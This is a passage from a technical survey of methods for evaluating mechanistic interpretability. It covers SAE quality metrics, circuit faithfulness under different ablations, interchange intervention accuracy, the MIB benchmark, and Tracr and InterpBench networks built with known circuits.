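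Another experiment tested whether the measures can distinguish similar SAEs, which is what researchers usually need. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and split the variation in every score into differences between variants, differences between training runs, and fluctuations within a run. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were RAVEL and two settings of the larger sparse-probing test. The measures' rankings of the variants were nearly unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four more varied SAEs.

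### Agreement with known quality

Even a perfectly repeatable measure could measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench measures. A sparse-probing task might be to determine whether feature 1,347 is active. Some tasks combine two or three features, because a nameable concept may not be a single feature in the network. For example, "the letter L" might combine a feature for capital L with one for lower-case l.

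The tasks also include negative controls. The features are ordered by frequency, and Chanin assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the first 4,096. A good measure of the SAE should therefore not depend on how well the SAE does on tasks that involve only later features.

The table gives rank correlations between each measure and the two recovery scores across the 35 SAEs. Chanin counts a measure as successful if it tracks either score.

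| Measure and task | Latents | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Sparse probing, single features (control) | 16 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (control) | 16 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (control) | 10 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
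| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing correlates fairly well with MCC, and its correlations with MCC on the control tasks are small enough to be chance. Its negative correlations with F1 on those tasks are harder to explain by chance. They may arise because SAEs with more active latents contain more traces of rare features but also produce more false positives, which lower F1.

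Sparse probing also saturates on single features. Probes using 16 latents had an accuracy above 0.99 for nearly all the trained SAEs, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test can't separate a good SAE from a mediocre one on a task this easy. Probing for combinations of features leaves more room for differences.

Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with MCC at its usual setting, and a higher correlation on the control tasks, where there should have been none. With 500 latents its correlation with MCC rose to 0.60, but at that setting the score also falls during training.

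On spurious correlation removal at 10 latents, a metric that otherwise looks acceptable, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE. Chanin built the perfect SAE from the true directions of the first 4,096 features, with exactly the right activations, and its MCC and F1 are both 1. It lacks the other 12,288 features, but that doesn't explain why the 11 SAEs scored higher, because every task in this test used features that it has.

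A possible explanation is that the test always removes the same number of latents. If it removes ten from a perfect SAE, one is enough to remove a single unwanted feature, and removing the other nine may also remove useful information. In a worse SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents, the test should remove all ten. This would also explain why the correlation with quality becomes negative when the test removes hundreds of latents.

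### Shuffled directions

Chanin also deliberately damaged a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the directions in the decoder, so each latent was active on the right inputs but had the wrong direction. Another had random weights and the same sparsity as the original.

| Measure | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
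| Sparse probing, larger test | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Description score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the directions did not change the sparse probing or description scores, which fits the high scores that Korznikov and colleagues got with frozen random decoders. Sparse probing doesn't use the directions that MCC measures, so the two scores can correlate only because ordinary training learns the encoder and decoder together. The correlation might not hold for an unusual design.

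Chanin recommends avoiding spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, and considers the larger sparse-probing test the most reliable of the six measures. The evidence supports this advice, but following it leaves RAVEL as the only recommended measure that would detect if an SAE's directions were wrong.

### From synthetic data to language models

SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a single direction and that only a few features are active at a time. Real networks may not work like this. Some concepts may need several dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that there may be other complications nobody has thought to model. Researchers also don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated.

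Some results do depend on how the synthetic features are set up. When Chanin repeated the comparison, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC was 0.30 with features half as common, −0.10 with features 1.5 times as common, and 0.90 with features that varied more in strength. Chanin takes this as further evidence that spurious correlation removal is an unreliable measure, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few for even a rank correlation of 0.90 to be statistically significant.

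The controls also changed when features were more common. Sparse probing on single features that the SAE supposedly lacked then had a correlation of 0.73 with MCC, including the damaged SAEs and the perfect one. Chanin's explanation is that a probe can detect such a feature indirectly, through latents for other features that tend to occur with it. The clean result on the standard data is therefore partly due to how rare its later features are.

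The evidence against spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation comes from synthetic data and from training on a real language model, during which both scores fell. The evidence for sparse probing is weaker. It passed on data that fits the assumptions behind SAEs, but Chanin accepts that it could still have biases on language models that no current test would reveal.

Chanin could not test RAVEL or the description score against known features because the synthetic data consists only of lists of numbers. The description score needs text that a person or model can read, and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can change. RAVEL's scores are highly repeatable, but a score can be repeatable without measuring how good an SAE is.

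## Scoring circuits and variables by intervention

RAVEL scores an SAE by editing a network's activations and checking its answers. Researchers test circuits similarly, by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the network still behaves as before. They can also test a claim about what a component represents by replacing its activation with the one from another input and checking whether the network gives the predicted answer.

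### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The most studied circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure of this behaviour is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) proposed three criteria for such a circuit. Let $N$ be the whole network, $C$ the circuit, and $m(C)$ the logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated. Let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit without the components in $K$.

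- **Faithfulness:** $|m(N) - m(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** $|m(N \setminus K) - m(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some $K$ for which $|m(C \setminus K) - m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

Suppose a network outputs 5 if component P or Q is present and 0 if neither is. The circuit {P} is faithful but incomplete, because removing P leaves the full network's output at 5 but lowers the circuit's output to 0. The circuit {P, Q} is complete. Removing P from it lowers the output from 5 to 0 only if Q has already been removed. The minimality test includes $K$ so that it does not count such backups as unnecessary.

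In the IOI circuit, removing one attention head lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24 when three similar heads had already been removed. For 16 of the circuit's heads, the changes ranged from 0.19 to 1.30, and there is no natural cut-off for calling a change large. Completeness is harder to check because it has to hold for every subset of the circuit, and a circuit with 20 components has over a million subsets.

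The criteria can also conflict. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of a model's preference for the right answer. An enlarged set of 189 heads did better than the whole model but was no longer a small circuit.

### Two circuits under three ablations

Many researchers now rescale faithfulness so that 0 means no better than ablating everything ($\varnothing$) and 1 means the same as the whole network:

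$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose a network's logit difference is the sum of the outputs of four components.

| Component | Output on this input | Average output | Output on another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The whole network scores 10. To test the circuit {A, B}, a researcher keeps their outputs, 4 and 3, and replaces the outputs of C and D. Zero ablation gives 4 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 7. Mean ablation gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 9. Resampling, which uses values from the other input, gives 4 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 4. Ablating all four components gives 0 with zero ablation, 5 with mean ablation and 0 with resampling.

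| Circuit | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| {A, C} | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first circuit scores better under zero ablation, the two tie under mean ablation, and the second scores better under resampling. B has the same output on every input, so only zero ablation changes it. C matters most under resampling, but mean ablation leaves it unchanged because its output on this input equals its average.

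### How far the score can move

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every test of a circuit by intervention: how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths; what replacement value to use; which token positions to ablate; whether to destroy the behaviour or restore it; and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. Each of the seven earlier studies they reviewed combined these choices differently.

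The IOI circuit originally scored 87% when whole components were mean-ablated at specified positions. Ablating individual connections (edges) instead gave a median score well over 100%. This is worrying because the original claim was about specific connections, so ablating edges should be the most suitable test. Scores were generally lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every position rather than only at specified ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

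A score above 100% usually means the circuit leaves out components that work against the measured answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) gives this explanation for a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 (348%).

The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 0.98, but averaging the ratios for each prompt gives 5.4. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit behaves nothing like the network on many prompts.

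One paper concludes that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit must perform. In a small network compiled from a known program, one connection carries only the positions of tokens. Positions are the same on every input, so replacing the connection's value with its value from another input changes nothing, while setting it to zero removes information the network needs. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Three circuit discovery methods that use resampling seemed to make mistakes when judged against the zero-ablation circuit. All three were perfect when they were adapted to score connections and judged against the resampling circuit.

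### Overlap with a reference circuit

If researchers already have a circuit for a task, they can check how much of it a new method recovers. The usual score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets of components. If a method picks 15 components, including 9 of the 15 heads in the known circuit, its IoU is 9/21, or 0.43.

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) introduced the software library CircuitKIT and used it to compare six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2.

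| Method | How it chooses | Faithfulness, resampling | Faithfulness, zero | Reference heads found | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each edge's effect from a gradient | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 of 15 | 0.43 |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients along a path between two inputs | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 of 15 | 0.43 |
| EAP-GP | As EAP-IG, with a path adapted to the network | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 of 15 | 0.50 |
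| ACDC | Removes edges one by one if the output barely changes | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 of 15 | 0.07 |
| IBCircuit | Learns which components to keep | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 of 15 | 0.20 |
| CD-T | Traces each component's contribution without gradients | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 15 | 0.00 |

CD-T is faithful under both ablations, but its top 15 components include none of the reference heads. EAP-GP finds the most reference heads but does poorly under zero ablation. CD-T's lack of overlap is partly because 12 of its top 15 components are MLPs (the layers between attention layers) and the reference list contains only attention heads, so it could have found at most three. The faithfulness scores also come from larger circuits than the 15 components used for overlap, so CD-T's full circuit may well include some reference heads.

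Overlap and faithfulness can disagree because a network may have several sets of components that can each perform the task. Measuring overlap also assumes that the reference circuit is correct, although researchers found it with one particular ablation. ACDC scored poorly partly because the protocol forced its variable number of edges into a fixed number of components.

### Different circuits for the same task

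*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. In each of five conditions, the words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. Running ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different bands.

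The circuits for rare and common words therefore seem to differ slightly, but edges found in only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The study also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected that difference. This makes it more likely that the copying circuits share a mechanism, at least at the level of whole components.

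The study also compared edge-level and source-level evaluation of circuits. If a circuit includes one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation keeps only that edge, while source-level evaluation keeps all 100. Source-level evaluation therefore tests a much larger circuit than the one the method found, and it raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Rankings of methods also vary between studies. In an edge-level comparison at equal circuit size, EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the accuracy of the larger Pythia models, while ACDC recovered 79–99%. This ranking is the reverse of CircuitKIT's, although the two studies used different models, tasks and protocols.

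Other 2026 studies varied the prompts, the threshold and the training run. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges. The circuit from prompts about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such prompts, while one from prompts about letters scored 0.42 on them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads sufficient for IOI. In GPT-2, this set had three heads at a threshold of 0.9 and four at 0.95. In five versions of the model trained from different random seeds, two heads were enough at 0.9.

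The measured overlap between two circuits can depend on how ties in the scores are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten highest-scoring heads in two networks trained to predict steps in formal proofs. The IoU was 0.67, but many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking the heads in list order. If every head tied, this rule would pick the same ten from both networks and give an IoU of 1. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the IoU fell to 0.03. They recommend reporting the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline along with the extraction method and threshold.

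### Interchange intervention accuracy

A circuit says where a computation happens. To test what a part of it represents, researchers write down an algorithm with named variables and match one variable to some of the network's activations. They then compare interchange interventions on the two. For a base input $b$ and a second input $c$, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,c)} \mathbb{1}\left[N_{u \leftarrow u(c)}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b)\right]$$

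where $n$ is the number of pairs, $N$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $u$ is the chosen activations and $X$ is the variable. Each pair counts as 1 if both give the same answer after the swap, and 0 otherwise.

For example, one algorithm for adding two-digit numbers has a variable for whether to carry a one. The base input is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the second is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Replacing the variable's value for the base input with its value for the second changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. If the network also answers 32 when the corresponding activations are replaced in the same way, this supports the claim that those activations represent the carry.

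As with RAVEL, an intervention that does nothing scores 0.5 if half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged.

A variable may lie along a direction that no single neuron matches. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. If the rows of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the altered activations are

$$h' = h_b + R^\top R\,(h_c - h_b)$$

This gives the base run the second input's values along those directions and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. For example, along the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the base activations (3, 4) have a value of 5 and the second input's activations (8, 9) have a value of 12. The swap changes (3, 4) to (7.2, 9.6), which also has a value of 12. Training adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's predictions, and the researcher then measures IIA on new pairs.

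Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a direction by training on how interventions along it change the network's output, whereas a probe is trained to predict a variable from the network's activations. DAS therefore avoids directions that have no effect on the output, but it could still find one that produces the right answers in a way the network never normally uses.

### Can a flexible map align anything?

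DAS assumes that variables lie along directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They allow any reversible map from activations to a new set of numbers, swap some of those numbers, and map the result back.

A map with perfect IIA provably exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activations that lead to it. The algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers, and the network must solve the task. The proof works because the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough map can look up the value of any variable. After the swap, the map can produce activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

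Their experiments on IOI used Pythia models and an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the names appear. A non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler task, deciding whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, linear maps did worse in the last layer of a small trained network. Non-linear maps were almost perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map.

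Sutter and colleagues note that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists. Finding it could require perfect knowledge of the network and the inputs, and the map might fail on new inputs. This caveat applies more to the theorem than to the experiments, which measured IIA on held-out examples. In practice, the maps failed on one algorithm, which copies the first object. Every kind of map scored about 50% on it, and the non-linear map seems to have failed because it was too small.

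Another reply is to allow only linear maps. On IOI, these maps scored close to perfect only once the largest model was fully trained, so linear DAS did distinguish a trained network from a random one. However, it may miss variables that networks represent non-linearly, and there is evidence that such variables exist.

The problem closely resembles the older one with flexible probes, and similar remedies apply. Sutter and colleagues point out that Arora and colleagues adapted control tasks to these methods in 2024. The complexity of the map is also informative. A map with eight layers aligned the largest model at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers succeeded only at later stages. An IIA score is therefore much more informative when reported with the kind of map used and the score that map achieves on an untrained network.

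### The MIB benchmark for circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with fixed data, so that researchers can compare methods under the same conditions. It has two tracks, one that scores methods for finding circuits and one that scores methods for locating variables. The four shared tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, and a fifth that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

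Methods in the circuit track are scored at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the whole network, with 0 the best score. Suppose faithfulness is 0 with no edges, 1.4 with half of them and 1 with all of them. Joining these points with straight lines and taking the area underneath gives a CPR of 0.95. The distances from 1 are 1, 0.4 and 0, and the same calculation gives a CMD of 0.45. The CPR is close to the whole network's value of 1 only because faithfulness above 1 at some circuit sizes offsets faithfulness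 below 1 at others.

The table averages CMD over the 11 combinations of task and model on which all these methods ran.

| Method | Average CMD |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.07 |
| EAP | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.09 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG applied to whole components | 0.32 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.61 |
| Random edges | 0.72 |

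EAP-IG with a path between inputs did best overall, on both CMD and CPR. Methods that learn which edges to keep were competitive where they were practical to run. Mean ablation did worse, partly because the benchmark tests circuits by resampling. Methods that score whole components did badly because including a component adds all its outgoing edges.

Measuring each edge's effect exactly, instead of estimating it from gradients, gave a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen. This method is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. It also tests edges one at a time, so it can miss backups like P and Q.

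The area gives little weight to small circuits, because sizes below 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and everything at 5% would have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as most of the best results. The whole curve is more useful to researchers who want a circuit small enough to understand.

### The MIB benchmark for variables

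The variable track adds RAVEL and mostly uses IIA. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four other methods. The simplest method swaps the full list of activations. The other three learn which neurons, principal components or SAE latents to swap. DAS and these three all use the algorithm's predictions in training, but only DAS uses them to learn the directions themselves. The table shows average IIA across layers for Llama-3.1, with the best layer in brackets.

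| Method | Position of answer, ARC | Position of answer, colour questions | Carry in addition | Country of a city, RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 (84) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Selected neurons | 69 (82) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 72 (83) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Selected SAE latents | 55 (67) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| All activations | 47 (72) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

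DAS did best almost everywhere, as expected from its extra supervision. SAE latents scored lower on average than plain neurons in all 16 comparisons across Gemma and Llama. The result covers only public SAEs and variables researchers had named in advance, but it is strong evidence against using these SAEs to locate a known variable, since selecting neurons is simpler and works better.

No method clearly found the carry variable. Gemma's results were at chance, and Llama's were weak. We can't tell from a low IIA alone whether the methods failed or the models add numbers without a carry.

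### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the edge scores from several methods and raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 to 2.43, from 1.85 with EAP-IG. Another resampled the training data and removed edges whose estimated effect changed sign. This matched or slightly improved on the best CMD in several cases but did worse than EAP-IG on Llama's colour questions (0.45 against 0.14). The third team scored whole paths through the network, and its CMD for IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen. No method was best on both CPR and CMD.

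In the variable track, one team added non-linear functions to DAS training. On RAVEL with Llama, average IIA rose from 58 to 70 for a city's country and from 63 to 72 for its language. A version with one simple non-linear function did about as well as a more flexible one but did not improve on DAS for the carry variable.

Arad and colleagues warn, citing Sutter and colleagues' result, that a flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. They also say that the more flexible version uses its extra layers only during training, which may reduce this risk. Running both versions on a network with random weights would show how much of the improvement comes from the method alone.

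## Networks built to contain a known circuit

A circuit found in a trained language model is an unreliable reference answer. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 by resampling one component at a time. On average, GPT-2 answered wrongly on 2.8% of prompts when the component was in the circuit and 0.9% when it was outside, and some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. These averages exclude the first MLP, which the circuit's discoverers did not study; resampling it made 99.9% of the answers wrong. A discovery method whose result differs from such a circuit may well be right. To get a more trustworthy reference, researchers build networks around a circuit they choose in advance.

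### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions each position reads from and averages their values, as an attention head does.

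This program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. Tracr compiles the program as follows:

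1. Trace the program into a graph of operations, and list the values that each variable can take.
2. Translate each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head, using hand-written templates.
3. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts whose results it needs.
4. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and write out the weight matrices.

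The resulting network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the tokens, their positions and a constant), one holds `is_x`, and one holds `frac_prevs`. The network has two attention layers, each followed by an MLP. The first attention layer does nothing, because the program begins with an elementwise operation. The first MLP looks up each token and writes `is_x`. The second attention layer attends equally to all positions up to the current one and writes the average of `is_x` into `frac_prevs`, and the second MLP does nothing.

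| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x`, from the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At position 3, for example, the head gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the first three tokens, whose marks are 1, 0 and 0. An ordinary attention head can't give other positions a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, which makes those weights negligible. The circuit consists of one MLP and one attention head, and a discovery method should find only these two.

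### Why compiled networks are too easy

Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. Each variable has its own axes, so there is no superposition, and one can read the variables directly from single units. Lindner and colleagues warn that an interpretability tool might exploit these properties, and that passing a test on compiled networks is a minimum requirement.

*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a model on about 533,000 pairs of programs and compiled weights to recover the program from the weights. On 1,000 further programs, 73% of its answers behaved exactly like the original program, and 26% were identical to it. The model may have got some of these right by recognizing programs equivalent to ones seen in training, because about 60% of the programs in a sample of the data behaved the same as at least one other. Thurnherr and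 Riesen don't expect the method to work on ordinary networks as it stands, since training produces dense weights without such a clear structure.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more natural by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The running-fraction network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. At 8 dimensions, the matrix discarded the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need, and stored the positions in overlapping directions.

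When they compressed a network that sorts numbers, however, its method changed. The original stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, but the compressed network seems to have stored it as a single value. Its accuracy was almost perfect, yet the cosine similarity between the two networks' layer outputs averaged only about 0.8. The program no longer described the network exactly, so the known answer was only partly correct for the compressed network.

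### Training a network around a circuit

Gupta and colleagues train a network to contain the same circuit as a compiled network, which serves as the specification. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the circuit needs, so some heads are left outside it. They assign each head in the compiled network to a random head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP to the MLP in that layer. They then train the new network with interchange interventions, which earlier researchers had used only to test networks or to train them less strictly.

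The interchange loss penalises any difference between the two networks after matching swaps:

$$\sum_{b,c} \text{Loss}\left(H_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b),\; N_{u \leftarrow u(c)}(b)\right)$$

Here $H$ is the compiled network, $N$ is the new network, $b$ and $c$ are two inputs, $X$ is a component of the program, and $u$ is the component assigned to $X$. This trains $N$ directly for high interchange intervention accuracy.

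The loss never touches components outside the circuit, so they can still take part in the computation. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes $3x + 2$ and a network of three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the network adds up these three values:

| Component | Computes | When x = 1 | When x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3x | 3 | 15 |
| Outside P | x + 2 | 3 | 7 |
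| Outside Q | −x | −1 | −5 |
| Output | 3x + 2 | 5 | 17 |

The output is correct for every input when no component is changed. If the input is 1 and the circuit component takes its value from the input 5, the output is 15 + 3 − 1 = 17, as the program predicts, so the interchange loss is zero. But if only P takes its value from the input 5, the output changes from 5 to 3 + 7 − 1 = 9, although a component outside the circuit should have no effect. This happens because P and Q both depend on the input, and their effects cancel out only when both take their values from the same input.

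The strictness loss penalises this:

$$\sum_{b,c} \text{Loss}\left(y_b,\; N_{w \leftarrow w(c)}(b)\right)$$

where $w$ is a component outside the circuit and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. A third loss keeps the network accurate when nothing is swapped. Gupta and colleagues call the whole procedure strict interchange intervention training.

The first version of the procedure swapped one outside component at a time. This catches P and Q but can miss components that back each other up. Swapping every outside component together would catch backups but miss P and Q, because 3 + 7 − 5 is still 5. For later networks, Gupta and colleagues include each outside component in the swap with probability one half, which tests many combinations.

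The InterpBench collection began with 16 networks based on Tracr programs and one with a simplified IOI circuit. It now has 86 networks, nearly all based on Tracr programs.

### How cleanly the circuit is planted

Networks trained without the strictness loss often had outside components with large effects. With the strictness loss, resampling any one outside component changed at most 9% of the outputs in the 16 main networks, and in most of them it changed almost none. Mean ablation gave the same result.

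In a network that compares the shares of opening and closing tokens so far, setting a component outside the planted circuit to zero (zero ablation) changed a median of 75% of the outputs. The strictness loss lets these components add a constant, which zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

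A circuit that is correct by construction can still look unfaithful under a standard test, which mean-ablates everything outside the circuit at once. In the InterpBench version of the running-fraction network, essentially no outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original after this ablation, and only 84% stayed within 0.25, a large tolerance for a fraction between 0 and 1. On the 14 classification tasks, accuracy after the ablation ranged from 63% to 100%. The procedure used to build these networks guaranteed that changing any one outside component wouldn't matter, but it didn't guarantee that the circuit would work alone. Changing many components together may also produce activations that never occurred in training.

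### How natural the networks are

To check how realistic the compiled and InterpBench networks were, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks and compared them with both. In one check, they compared the distributions of weights in the networks for the running-fraction task. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 between the ordinary and compiled networks and 0.16 between the ordinary and InterpBench networks.

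Gupta and colleagues also checked whether a circuit discovery method behaves similarly on InterpBench networks and ordinary ones. They ran ACDC at different thresholds, mean-ablated the parts it rejected, and recorded the accuracy. Across five tasks, the correlation with accuracy on the ordinary networks was 0.80 for InterpBench networks and 0.57 for compiled ones. ACDC also tended to find the circuit more easily in compiled networks.

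InterpBench improves on Tracr by these measures, but both measures are limited. Two networks can have the same distribution of weights but very different circuits. The ordinary networks are also as small as the planted ones and perform the same single task, so a planted network that resembles them may not resemble a language model. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on the collection because its networks have too few features to show superposition.

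### Which discovery methods find the circuit

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main networks: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two forms of subnetwork probing. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over components or edges and rewards masks that keep few of them. They scored each method by its AUROC for separating the circuit's edges from all others. The effect size in the table is the probability that ACDC's score on a random task is higher than the other method's score on a random task, so 0.5 means no difference.

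| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and subnetwork probing at identifying circuit components. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by people, showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, so the built-in circuits seem to have made the test more sensitive.

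The other two results are less clear. An effect size of 0.541 is very small, and with 16 tasks it would not be significant in an unpaired test. The p-values presumably come from a test that compares the methods task by task, in which case ACDC narrowly beat subnetwork probing on edges on most tasks. A p-value of 0.028 would also not be significant after correcting for the ten comparisons between the five methods. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference is not significant, but 16 tasks are too few to rule out a modest gap.

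EAP's poor result may be a side effect of how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap in the validation data. EAP relies on gradients, so its estimates are poor when the gradients are very small. On MIB's mostly pretrained models, EAP did almost as well as EAP-IG.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

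Researchers can also use planted circuits to test the scores themselves. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a researcher who already has two circuits can use faithfulness to tell which is better. They used ten tasks from InterpBench and four with circuits that people had found in pretrained models. Those four are IOI, completing acronyms, completing documentation for Python code, and "Greater-Than", in which the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt.

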